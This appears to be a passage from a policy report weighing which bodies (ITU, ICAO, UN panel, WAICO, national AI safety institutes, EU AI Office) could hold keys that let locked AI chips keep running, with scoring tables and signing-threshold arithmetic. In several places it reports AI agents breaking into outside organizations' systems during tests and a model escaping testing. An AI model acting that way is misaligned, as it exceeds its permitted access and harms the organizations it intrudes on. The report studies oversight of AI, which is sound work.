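| Test | ITU | ICAO | Reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independence | 2 | 1 | The ITU's income is well spread, but it depends on one host state. ICAO relies more heavily on the US, although the passport directory has its own income |
| Competence: keeping a key | 1 | 2 | The ITU writes the standards. ICAO runs a directory and signs its master list, at lower stakes and with a contractor |
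| Competence: judging AI | 1 | 0 | The ITU works on AI standards and agent security but would have to build a capacity to assess dangerous models |
| Balance | 3 | 2 | Different coalitions have won at the ITU. Western-led majorities have carried ICAO's main recent cases |
| Past conduct | 1 | 1 | The ITU has ruled against the US and Russia but under little pressure. ICAO resisted Russia and gave way to China |

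The ITU's top score for balance is generous, because a body where any side can win a vote can also produce a result that 55 states refuse to sign. Neither the ITU nor ICAO should decide when to pause, but ICAO would be the better choice if the job were only to keep a key and sign on another body's instructions.

### What would have to change

The ITU's constitution limits it to telecommunications and related technology. Members can amend it at a plenipotentiary conference, but the next regular one is due in 2030, and governments would then have to ratify the change. That leaves very little time if the chips are to be in wide use by 2032. ICAO's treaty is even harder to amend. In 2016 its members agreed to add four seats to the Council, but nine years later too few had ratified the change for it to take effect.

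A separate treaty would be quicker than amending an agency's founding treaty. ICAO supervises an international registry of financial claims on aircraft, which a company in Ireland operates. It got that job under the Cape Town Convention of 2001, a separate agreement among the states that wanted the registry, without any change to ICAO's founding treaty. States that wanted locked chips could make a similar agreement if the Council of ICAO or the ITU accepted the task.

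For either agency, the treaty would need to name the body that can order a pause, and to require the agency to keep signing unless that body tells it to stop. It should also protect the signing staff from their own Council, which could otherwise reverse a pause by ordering them to sign. The treaty should fund the signer separately, because members who won't let the ITU's basic unit of contribution rise may not want to pay for the work, even though the $6–8 million a year estimated earlier is only 3–4% of the agency's budget.

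The ITU would face more opposition than ICAO. The Internet Society wants the ITU's AI studies kept within its technical remit, and Western governments have spent more than a decade resisting a larger role for it in the internet. They would probably see a power to stop data centres as a far greater overreach. ICAO has fewer opponents on this subject because hardly anyone associates it with AI, but it would still have to bring the signing in-house, open a second site outside Canada and start meeting weekly deadlines.

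## New international bodies for AI

The treaties behind the ITU and ICAO are slow to amend, so it may be easier to found a new body to hold the keys. The UN and China have each set up new AI bodies since 2025, and political leaders and scientists have called for others. None of these bodies, existing or proposed, would have the power to withhold anything, so a chip-key scheme would need a much stronger institution.

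### The agency that the UN's experts didn't recommend

In September 2024 a UN advisory body of 39 experts published its final report, *Governing AI for Humanity*. The experts considered an international AI agency but did not recommend one, largely because they thought it was too early, with the technology changing quickly and its risks still uncertain. They preferred light structures that would connect existing efforts, and their seven recommendations included a scientific panel, a regular policy dialogue and a small AI office in the UN Secretariat. They also wrote that if the risks became more serious and more concentrated, governments might have to consider an institution able to monitor, verify and enforce.

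Governments agreed to create the panel and the dialogue that same month. The UN General Assembly set out the details a year later in *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025).

### The Panel and the Dialogue

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, who serve three-year terms in a personal capacity. The Secretary-General recommends candidates after an open call, and the General Assembly appoints the members. No more than two may share a nationality or an affiliation, UN employees can't serve, and candidates must disclose any conflicts of interest. Their main task is to summarize existing research in an annual report, and the report must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive".

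The Global Dialogue on AI Governance brings together governments and other interested parties for up to two days a year to discuss AI and share lessons, and its two co-chairs write a summary. The UN resolution that created the Dialogue and the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI gives neither body the power to inspect a laboratory, issue an order or hold anything on behalf of others.

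They don't have a budget of their own either. The Secretary-General must find staff for both "within existing resources", and governments, companies and foundations may make voluntary contributions, which must be disclosed. An AI company could therefore help pay for the Panel that assesses its industry. Disclosure may be enough to protect an annual report from a donor's influence, but it would be far too little for a body that could switch off the donor's chips.

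The resolution also limits both bodies to non-military AI, so the Panel can't even report on the military uses that worry Buterin most.

The Panel has worked quickly. The Assembly appointed its members in February 2026, and they released their first report in Geneva in July. In September they added a brief on AI safety and the loss of human control, according to WAM's *Guterres welcomes global call to control frontier AI models* (2026). Accascina welcomed the volume of the UN's work on AI but complained that the UN lacked the technical staff to examine a laboratory's work.

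The next scheduled events are a General Assembly meeting on 15 December 2026 and the second Dialogue, in New York in May 2027. The co-chairs of that Dialogue will hold talks among governments to find "common understandings on priority areas". In the session that begins in September 2027, the Assembly may decide whether to continue the Panel and the Dialogue. Either could therefore close in 2028, which makes them unsuitable holders of a key whose public half is built into chips in 2030.

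The UN General Assembly adopted the Panel's founding resolution without a vote. In February 2026, the Assembly appointed the Panel's members by 117 votes to 2. The United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. The American delegate called the Panel an overreach of the UN's mandate and competence.

### Two proposals from autumn 2026

On 21 September 2026, Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, launched an appeal for control of frontier AI models at the UN in New York (President of the Republic of Finland, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*, 2026). The appeal's 22 original signatories include the leaders of Germany, Canada, Australia, Singapore, Kenya and South Africa, and the president of the European Commission.

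They want companies to accept mandatory testing before deployment and give independent evaluators enough access to assess the risks. They want governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also ask UN member states to "explore creating an international institution, able to set standards, enable verification, and convene states" when AI passes certain capability thresholds.

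These powers are weaker than the ones the UN's experts had in mind for a future agency, because they don't include enforcement. Even "enable verification" could mean anything from sending inspectors to publishing a method for others to use. Convening states is the power closest to what a chip-key scheme needs, since the signers would need somebody to tell them when to pause. But the states might meet and fail to agree, and signers acting on their instructions would then have to keep signing unless their own rules required them to stop.

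Støre compared the institution to the IAEA, according to Anews. Stubb would also prefer something like the IAEA inside the UN, but he wants to keep other options open so that nobody rejects the idea merely because the UN would run it. Støre would like the G7, and the G20 under Britain's coming presidency, to take up the idea, according to DCNews' *22 de state susțin apelul pentru menținerea inteligenței artificiale „sub control uman”*, which relays a Politico interview.

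The United States, China, Britain and France were not among the first signatories, as the Hindustan Times reported in *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models*. The Netherlands did sign, and it has the most obvious hold over the chip supply of any signatory because ASML is Dutch. The Dutch government could make locks on AI chips a condition of exporting ASML's machines, but the appeal does not propose this.

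The second proposal came on 13 October, when around 400 scientists from 34 countries, including the pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, called for an international body to deal with AI systems capable of cyberattacks. According to CNA's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI*, the body would set containment standards for the whole industry and keep a registry of significant security incidents, which should eventually become public. The scientists also want developers to keep frontier models cut off from outside networks at first, under independent oversight.

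This is a narrower job than the one Støre and Stubb describe, and probably easier to start. Part of the argument for it also counts against anything as drastic as a global off-switch. The scientists blame some of the recent break-ins by AI systems on "an irresponsible lapse in standard cybersecurity practices", according to Lowyat.NET's *Over 400 Scientists Call For International Oversight Of Cyber-Capable AI*. Better isolation would have prevented those break-ins without stopping any chips. Still, key holders now lack a record of incidents that doesn't depend on each company's own account, and a registry would give them one.

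### China's World AI Cooperation Organization

China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2025. Representatives of 29 countries signed its founding agreement on 16 July 2026 in Shanghai, where it is based, according to *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026). The signatories included Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan and South Africa (RIA Novosti gives the full list). Five more countries, including Iran and Vietnam, signed on 31 July (Fudan University, *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives*, 2026). The total later reached 38.

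The Business Times' *The real purpose of Waico, China's AI club* notes that no G7 or EU country was among the first 29. Kazakhstan, Kenya and South Africa signed both the WAICO agreement and the Norwegian-Finnish appeal, so they would be natural go-betweens if anyone tried to join the two efforts.

The WAICO agreement creates only two organs, a Council that takes the decisions and a Secretariat, according to Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law. The Council elects a chairperson with regard to geographical balance, but the agreement does not define the chair's powers, and Magliveras presumes that the Council's rules will. The Council can also create subsidiary bodies and working groups, according to SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*, so in principle it could set one up to keep a chip key. But WAICO's stated aims are cooperation,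 wider access to AI and its safe development, and none of these gives it authority over a member's data centres. Kazakhstan's government described WAICO's remit as exclusively civilian in a draft reported by Mail.ru News.

WAICO operates outside the UN system (Caixin Global, 2026), but Chinese officials call the UN the "main channel" for AI governance and WAICO a "useful supplement", according to Pandaily's *China Proposes “World AI Cooperation Organization” at WAIC 2025*. In Shanghai, Guterres called WAICO a "natural development" of an initiative Xi Jinping announced in 2023, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026).

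By late 2026 the organization was only starting to exist in practice. China's legislature had ratified the agreement by early November. A foreign ministry spokesman said China would now work to get WAICO physically running, with a focus on building AI capacity in developing countries (Mchunu, 2026, *China Ratifies Its New World AI Cooperation Organization, With 38 Founding Members*). Russia's government accepted the agreement soon afterwards. Klerk.ru, a Russian business site, gives 26 November as the date the agreement takes effect, but it gives the same date for the Russian decree and may have confused the two.

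WAICO has also held its first summit, in Beijing. Tehran Times' *Iran proposes WAICO to establish specialized department on AI ethics* reports that Iran proposed a department for AI ethics there, and that an Iranian diplomat called for fair and affordable access to computing power and warned against "unilateral coercive measures". If other members also joined to get computing power, they want more chips and may not like a lock on them. But a blanket pause would stop far more computing power in the United States than in most WAICO countries, which some members might welcome.

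Washington would never accept WAICO as one of three signers. Under a 3-of-3 rule, its secretariat in Shanghai could stop every locked chip in America by failing to sign once. Washington would assume that Beijing had ordered this, even if it hadn't.

### The American objection and the talks with China

The US government objects to a global authority for AI. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the UN Security Council in September 2025 that the United States totally rejected "all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control and global governance of AI". He repeated the objection in Delhi in February 2026, arguing that AI can't lead to a brighter future under bureaucracies and centralized control. He says that sovereign nations should make these decisions, and that officials use talk of risk as an excuse to take the decisions over.

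A blanket signature may be the most centralized form of control. The US also voted against a panel that only summarizes research, so it would presumably fight much harder against a body that could stop its data centres.

But Kratsios objected to control by international bodies, which leaves room for a deal between governments. Washington and Beijing announced a dialogue on AI in late September 2026, which The Business Times took as a sign that both want some guardrails. The dialogue includes no third party that could overrule either government. China hasn't given up on its own organization, WAICO, and in November its ambassador in Washington invited the US to join, according to UA.News' *China calls on US to join Waico ahead of APEC summit*. If the US accepted, it would contradict nearly everything Kratsios has said on the subject.

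A chip-key system that came out of the dialogue would probably follow the flexHEG design, with the US and China as approvers. An international signer might be added later, perhaps to break deadlocks or represent other countries. But the two governments might also talk for years without discussing chip locks.

### Scores for the bodies that exist

| Test | UN Panel | WAICO | Reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
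| Independence | 1 | At most 1 | The Panel lives on the UN's existing resources, and its largest payer opposes it. China proposed WAICO, hosts it and is leading the work of setting it up |
| Competence: keeping a key | 0 | 0 | Neither has equipment or a record |
| Competence: judging AI | 1 | 0 | The Panel's members are experts, but they summarize research and don't test models. WAICO is still setting up |
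| Balance | 3 | 1 | The Panel limits each nationality to two members out of 40. The US is missing from WAICO |
| Past conduct | 1 | 1 | Nobody has seriously pressed either |

The Panel's score of 3 for balance is easier to earn than the ITU's score, because governments have less reason to fight over seats on a body that makes no decisions. The institutions that Støre, Stubb and the scientists want can't be scored because nobody has written their rules.

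### A body with a good design and no record

The founders of a new body could avoid many of the faults described so far by writing protections for its head, signing sites and funding into the charter. They could also hire staff specifically for this job, whereas the ITU would have to retrain people who joined to manage radio frequencies.

Voting rules would be much harder to agree on, because they help determine which countries join. Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* compares several cases. The International Seabed Authority, which regulates deep-sea mining, has no weighted voting and failed to get the US to join. ITER, a project to develop fusion energy, includes the US, China, Russia, India and the EU. It gives the EU 45% of the vote and each other member about 10%, and it requires unanimity on many issues.

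ITER is an encouraging precedent, since it has kept rival powers inside one expensive technical project. But its unanimity rule would be a serious flaw in a body that orders pauses. The country running the dangerous system could block a pause, and if ending one also required unanimity, any single member could keep the chips off indefinitely. One compromise would be to let half the votes start a two-week pause and require two-thirds to extend it. A small group could then pause the chips briefly in an emergency but couldn't shut down the industry for a year.

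Forethought's account of Intelsat suggests why a leading power might accept such rules. The US could have built a communications satellite system alone in the 1960s, but it gave up some control to get the good publicity of an international organization. The comparison is weak because losing some control over satellites never threatened to stop a whole American industry.

Even a good design can't show an assessor whether the people inside a new body would stand up to a government. Waiting may not help, because if there is a 20% chance each year that a powerful state seriously presses the body, there is a 33% chance that it gets through its first five years untested. The founders should therefore give it work that will start arguments early, while the stakes are low.

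The scientists' incident registry would be a good test of whether a new body can be trusted with a key. Sooner or later an American company and a Chinese one will each want an embarrassing entry delayed, and their governments will probably take their side. Publishing both entries by a fixed deadline would be evidence that the registry's staff can resist that pressure. If they hold one back because a government asked, everyone will learn, with little harm done, that the registry shouldn't have a key.

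The body could also make its signing decisions on paper for a few years. Each week it would record whether it would have signed and why, deposit the record with an outside auditor, and publish it six months later. Assessors could then check whether it would have noticed something like the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, an AI development platform, in time, and whether it would have stopped the world's chips over an incident that better isolation could have prevented. Like practice signatures, though, paper decisions would show little about whether the body would have the courage to make the same decisions when they took effect.

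The main difficulty is that chipmakers must choose the public keys when a new body would have almost no track record. They could get around this by building the new body's public key into the chips but leaving it inactive. A body founded in 2028 could make its key in time for chips produced in 2030, and its signature would count only after the existing keyholders had signed an activation message, perhaps in 2033. This would make the locks more complicated, and the existing keyholders might prefer never to share their power. The scheme's founders could require them to vote on activation by a set date and publish their reasons, which would at least make it embarrassing to refuse a body that had done well.

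## National AI safety institutes signing as a group

A few national governments have AI safety institutes that test AI models, often before release, and tell ministers and developers what they find. Unlike the organizations examined so far, these institutes employ teams that could test a new model this week and say how dangerous it is. A chip-key scheme could give seven of the institutes a key each and require signatures from any five.

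### The institutes and their network

Britain founded the first institute in November 2023 and now calls it the AI Security Institute (AISI). It belongs to the science ministry, had more than 100 technical staff by 2025, and costs about £66 million a year, according to the Greek news site Reporter.gr. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) notes that the institute has no legal power to make companies share their models and relies on their goodwill.

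The American institute, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), has had two previous names and is part of NIST, the Commerce Department's standards agency. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) puts its budget at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of AISI's. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) gives $11 million and a request for $28 million in 2027, while IFP, a Washington think tank, gives $15 million. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that the centre had no statute of its own in June 2026, when a House committee advanced a bill to create one.

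| Country | Body | Where it sits | Treaty ally of the US? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | AI Security Institute | Science ministry | Yes |
| United States | CAISSI | NIST, in the Commerce Department | (The US itself) |
| Japan | AI Safety Institute | A government IT agency | Yes |
| South Korea | AI Safety Institute | A state research institute | Yes |
| Canada | Canadian AI Safety Institute | Industry ministry | Yes |
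| Singapore | AI Safety Institute | A publicly funded university centre | No |
| India | IndiaAI Safety Institute | An IT ministry programme, working with universities | No |
| China | China AI Safety and Development Association | A coalition of universities and research institutes | No |

South Korea's AI law, in force since January 2026, allows the science minister to run such an institute, which gives it a legal basis but doesn't guarantee that it will survive. Canada's institute started in 2024 with C$50 million over five years. China launched its association in February 2025, but it has no single institute with a budget and a director that would be an obvious candidate to hold a key.

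Ten members launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) in San Francisco on 21 November 2024. They were Australia, Britain, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the US and the European Union, which takes part through its AI Office. India and China were not members.

In December 2025 the members renamed the group the "International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science", dropping "safety" from the name, and Britain became the coordinator. The UK government said the change reflected the group's long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. The members have jointly tested models in several languages, published lists of what they agree on, and produced a best-practice document around a meeting in Seoul, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement*. This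 work helps them compare results, but they have never had to reach a joint decision by a deadline.

### What the institutes know

Anthropic announced its Mythos model in April 2026 but withheld it from the public because it feared the model could find and exploit flaws in the world's networks. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that AISI was the only government body outside the US to get Mythos for safety testing, and that it published findings six days after the announcement. An institute that signs authorizations weekly would need to work at about that speed.

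The AI Security Institute's hardest cyber test so far is Zero Energy, a simulated company network that took five months to design, build and secure. According to the institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the builders worked through the likely threats, had the security design reviewed and planted no deliberate way in, so the model has to find its own route through the network.

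Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that ran to the end. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. A successful run cost a median of $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra and $429 with GPT-6 Astra. Twelve successes in 12 runs give 95% confidence that GPT-6.2 Astra would succeed more than 78% of the time under the same conditions.

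Those conditions helped the models. The network had no defenders, the testers had switched off the safeguards that normally stop a model from assisting an attack, and a setup error started the models further inside the network than AISI intended, though without any passwords. The result therefore shows a lot about what these models can do after getting a foothold in a network, but much less about how often they would get one. According to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026), AISI still calls the result a floor because the models behaved in ways it hadn't seen before.

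One test took five months to build, and a model solved it the first time anyone used it, which should worry a signer. If the institutes withheld a signature whenever a model passed their hardest test, they would have to keep building new tests for the rule to stay meaningful.

The AI Security Institute (AISI) also measures how far freely downloadable models lag behind the best closed ones. On cyber tasks, it found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, two Chinese models, perform about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap was six to ten months through most of 2025. Signers who wait to be certain that a closed model is dangerous may have only about half a year after its release before anyone can download a similar one.

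The American centre knows less about foreign opinion of its work than AISI does, but it has good access to AI models at home. Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed in May 2026 to let it examine models before release, according to the Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* (2026). The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* reports that Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, thinks AISI has more capacity overall.

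None of the institutes has a record of signing for others, but the American centre could get expert help from its parent agency, NIST, which writes the FIPS standards for hardware security modules.

### Renamed and redirected

In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute (AISI) the AI Security Institute. It said the institute would concentrate on serious risks such as cyberattacks and crime, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. AISI kept its staff and continued testing models.

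The American change went further. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned the US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. According to MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, it would be "industry's primary point of contact" in the government for testing. NIST's list of the centre's duties now includes guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments". A key holder with that duty would have a conflict of interest whenever other countries wanted a pause.

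In April 2026 the Trump administration hired a director for the centre and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST is now also its acting director. On 2 June an executive order gave the job of building classified cyber benchmarks to the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the cybersecurity agency CISA. A week later the Wall Street Journal reported that officials had restricted the centre. The Office of Senator Budd (2026) published a letter asking the White House to let the centre continue publishing its test results, after reports that it had to stop.

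The centre has still published some work. It assessed GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released on 16 June, and later issued voluntary advice on AI incidents with the NSA and CISA, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. But a report on a Chinese model is probably the easiest kind for an American agency to publish. Working with the NSA, part of the Defense Department, also makes the centre a poor fit for Buterin's seat with no military affiliation.

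The centre got its third name after a White House order of 29 September, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), told federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence". In November, two former officials told the Associated Press anonymously that someone had asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office. Some people think this arrangement could bring the centre more money and influence. It would also leave fewer steps between the president and the centre's decision to sign.

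None of these changes would have interrupted the weekly authorizations. The chip checks only the key, so a government could rename its institute, replace all of its staff and keep signing authorizations.

### Seventeen days without early access

Washington also showed in 2026 that it could restrict what another country's institute gets to see:

- **1 September.** Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 without giving it to AISI. This was the first time it had left AISI out of testing before a release.
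- **24 September.** Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from AISI until American agencies had tested them.
- **11 October.** The Telegraph reported that Washington had reversed course after lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister.

Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* reports that a senior American official told Politico that the US wanted to secure its own systems before sharing the models, and that the companies were American. Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency* reports that a British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg. The security reason has some merit, since a model that can break into networks also endangers the country that built it.

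The effect of the request is less certain. LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* says the request led Anthropic to withhold Mythos 5.1 from AISI, but the model came out more than three weeks before Politico's story, and the reports don't give the date of the request. According to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee chair that Anthropic had not given the model to anyone outside the US. He added that AISI had tested GPT-6 Astra before release, so it had not lost all access to new models.

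The worry for a key holder is that Washington only had to make a request, without a new law or any action against AISI. Between 24 September and 11 October, a weekly signer would have faced three Sunday deadlines without knowing what the newest American models could do. A 30-day limit like the one for lost nuclear-style inspections would not have helped, because access came back on day 17. A rule for AI would have to depend on whether the institute has tested each new frontier model.

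A key would also have given AISI bargaining power, since it could have refused to sign until it saw the models. But under a 5-of-7 rule, two other institutes would have had to refuse as well.

| Test | AISI | CAISSI | Reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independence | 0 | 0 | One government can replace the head and cut the budget |
| Competence: keeping a key | 1 | 1 | Both have related security skills, but neither has signed for others |
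| Competence: judging AI | 2 | 2 | Both test frontier models, at much lower stakes than a global halt |
| Balance (alone) | 0 | 0 | One state controls each |
| Past conduct | 1 | 0 | AISI's government got the block lifted, but nobody has tested AISI itself. CAISSI reportedly gave way on publishing |

Few government offices could refuse an instruction from their own president. That makes the zero for CAISSI's conduct harsh, but it is also a reason not to rely on a government office.

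### Five signatures out of seven

Suppose all the institutes in the table of countries except China's, seven in total, hold keys under a 5-of-7 rule. The rule tolerates accidents well, because chips keep running even if two signers miss a deadline in the same week.

The US and its allies would be five of the seven signers, exactly enough to keep the chips running whatever India and Singapore do. Britain and Canada are US allies through NATO, and Japan and South Korea through their own defence treaties. Stopping the chips takes three refusals, so the US could do it with two allies, but India and Singapore would need the US or one of its allies to join them. Choosing the signers from the network's members would make this imbalance worse. Six of the nine members besides the US are its treaty allies, so the US and its allies could fill all seven seats.

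Now add China and two countries outside the American alliances, for example Kenya and Indonesia. Neither is perfectly neutral. Both have joined WAICO, and Washington named Kenya a "major non-NATO ally" in 2024, a status that carries no defence guarantee. With ten signers, the threshold matters as much as the new members:

| | 5-of-7 | 5-of-10 | 7-of-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals needed to stop the chips | 3 | 6 | 4 |
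| Can the US and its four allies keep them running alone? | Yes | Yes | No |
| Can the US and its four allies stop them alone? | Yes | No | Yes |
| Can the other members keep them running alone? | No | Yes | No |
| Can the other members stop them alone? | No | No | Yes |

If the founders added three members but left the threshold at five, the US and its allies could still keep the chips running by themselves, so China's seat would matter little when the US opposed a pause. If the threshold rose to seven of the ten members, the US would need two signatures from outside its alliances to keep the chips running, and China would need three other members to refuse with it to stop them. Trump has called worldwide AI regulation a "globalist scheme", and his administration would be very unlikely to accept a rule that let India, Singapore, China and Kenya stop the chips over the objections of Washington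 and all its allies.

### Counting allies as separate signers

How independent five allied institutes would be as signers depends on what goes wrong. An accident at one wouldn't affect the others, since a fire in Ottawa won't stop anyone signing in Tokyo. But they are only partly independent for technical mistakes, because several use Inspect, AISI's free testing software, and most of the frontier models they want to test come from the same few American companies.

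Shared intelligence is another weakness. Britain, Canada and the US share a great deal of secret intelligence, and these three could stop every locked chip under the 5-of-7 rule. A false report about a Chinese training run might persuade all three to do so at once. Still, allies don't always draw the same conclusion. Canada stayed out of the 2003 invasion of Iraq, although the US and Britain both argued for war.

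Counting the institutes as independent signers is most misleading when the pressure comes from Washington. Suppose the US wants the chips to keep running during an emergency, its own institute signs as instructed, and each of the other six has an independent 10% chance of giving way. The chance that Washington gets the four extra signatures it needs is then 0.13%. If one threat, such as losing access to American models, would sway all four allies together, the chance is 10%.

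Under the 7-of-10 rule, the 10% chance falls to about 0.8%, because at least two of the five outsiders would also have to give in. But China may want its own chips running just as badly. If China signs willingly, the United States needs only one of the other four outsiders, and the chance rises to 3.4%.

The British case is some evidence that allies can act independently of the US, since Britain objected and apparently won within weeks. But it was asking for access that the US could grant without giving up much. A refusal to sign would shut down American data centres, and Britain depends on the US for much of its defence. When judging how well the group could resist that kind of pressure, it would be safer to count the US and its four allies as one signer, or perhaps two.

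The founders can set the threshold so that a group of allied signers can't control the chips alone. If the chips need signatures from k of the n members to keep running, g signers who might act together can't keep them running alone as long as k is greater than g, and can't stop them alone as long as n − k + 1 is greater than g. Both conditions can hold only if n is at least 2g + 1. With five allied signers, the scheme would therefore need at least eleven members, and with exactly eleven, the threshold would have to be six.

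Inviting fewer allies would be simpler. If the US, Britain and Japan signed alongside China, India, Singapore and Kenya under a 4-of-7 rule, the three allies could neither run nor stop the chips alone. The other four could do both if they all agreed, though India and China fought over their border as recently as 2020 and would find it awkward to act together. But a pause would need four refusals instead of three. If a dangerous system belonged to an American company and the three allies kept signing, the other four would all have to refuse every week for as long as the pause lasted.

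## The EU AI Office and other regional regulators

Since August 2026, the EU AI Office has been able to order a company to take an AI model off a market of about 450 million people, a power that the national institutes lack. The company can challenge the order in court.

The European Commission, the EU's executive, created the AI Office by its own decision in 2024 and runs it within its digital policy department, not as a separate agency. A key given to the Office would therefore belong to the Commission, which could reorganize the Office whenever it liked.

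The EU AI Office has no independent budget. It has more than 125 staff, according to the European Commission's *European AI Office*. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, told the European Parliament that it had more than 140, including over 40 in the AI safety unit (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*). *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) puts the evaluation unit at 36. Britain's AI Security Institute has a larger technical team but can't compel anyone.

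In November 2025, the European Commission was planning to hire 53 more people for the AI Office (Bertuzzi, 2025, *EU's AI Office seeks over 50 staff to support centralized operations*). The Commission's *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026) advertises about 40 contract posts for 2027, but only if the EU's budget allows them.

### From a letter to a market ban

The Office's strongest powers cover general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, describes three stages:

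1. The Office requires a developer to hand over documents and information.
2. If the answers are insufficient, or the Office's panel of outside scientists raises an alert, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint experts to do so. It can demand access to the model, including its source code.
3. If it finds a breach or a serious risk, it can require the developer to reduce the risk, restrict the model's sale, withdraw it or recall it.

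The European Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, but it calls technical discussions with developers its "first tool of choice".

Court review protects companies from a regulator that abuses its power, but it is slow. In 2004 the Commission ordered Microsoft to change how it sold Windows. The EU's courts took about six months to refuse Microsoft's request to suspend the order, and more than three years to decide the case. If the Office issued device-specific licences, a company that it wrongly refused could lose the use of its chips for months. With a blanket pause, the risk is instead that a judge could act quickly and end the pause by ordering the Commission to sign.

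### The first four months

The Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives the date as 29 August, but that must be wrong, because Borak (2026) had already reported the requests on 26 August in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*. More than 30 companies had to explain their training data and their handling of copyright. Developers of the most advanced models got questions about security, outside evaluation and monitoring.

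The harder case arose when AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organizations' systems during tests. Both companies told the Commission before the public found out, according to *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* (The Indian Express). They also handed over documents, but the Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a Euronews report relayed in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that by 24 November the Commission had asked both companies for more information, including the number of incidents and what they had changed since.

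By early December the Office had apparently not ordered a model off the market or fined a developer under these powers. Four months is a short time for a regulator, and asking questions first is reasonable, but an institution that signs chip authorizations every week would have to decide much sooner.

The AI Act exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, and some lawyers think this puts the incidents out of the Office's reach. A Commission official replied that the Act applies once a model escapes from testing and affects the EU market, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. Even if the courts agree with the official, taking a model off sale in Europe doesn't stop an American laboratory from running it. A chip key would give the Commission power over training and testing worldwide, much more than EU law gives it now.

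A legal right of access makes a difference. In May, before the AI Office could demand anything, OpenAI had offered the Commission access to a model and Anthropic had not, according to KFGO. The Office can now require access, which Britain's institute could not do when it lost early access in September. But the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves, according to an open letter to EU leaders that Uuk describes. Its signatories want the EU to be able to verify claims about computing power and test results.

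### How easily Europe changed the rules

No single government could close the Office or dismiss the commissioners above it. Each of the 27 member states nominates one commissioner, and the EU treaties forbid commissioners from taking instructions from governments. The European Parliament can dismiss the whole Commission, but only by a two-thirds vote.

The more realistic threat is that politicians change the law the Office works under, as they have just done. In July 2025 more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, asked for a two-year pause in parts of the AI Act. A Commission spokesman said there would be no pause, but in November the Commission proposed one for the rules on "high-risk" uses such as recruitment and medical devices. The change took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before most of those rules were due to apply, and postponed them to December 2027 and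 August 2028.

The Commission says the preparations were late. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) gives the official reasons: technical standards were not ready, member states had been slow to set up their authorities, and compliance was costing more than expected. It also states that the changes don't reduce the protection of health, safety and fundamental rights. The explanation is plausible, since companies can't follow standards that don't exist. But industry had also asked for the delay, and outsiders can't tell how much that influenced the decision.

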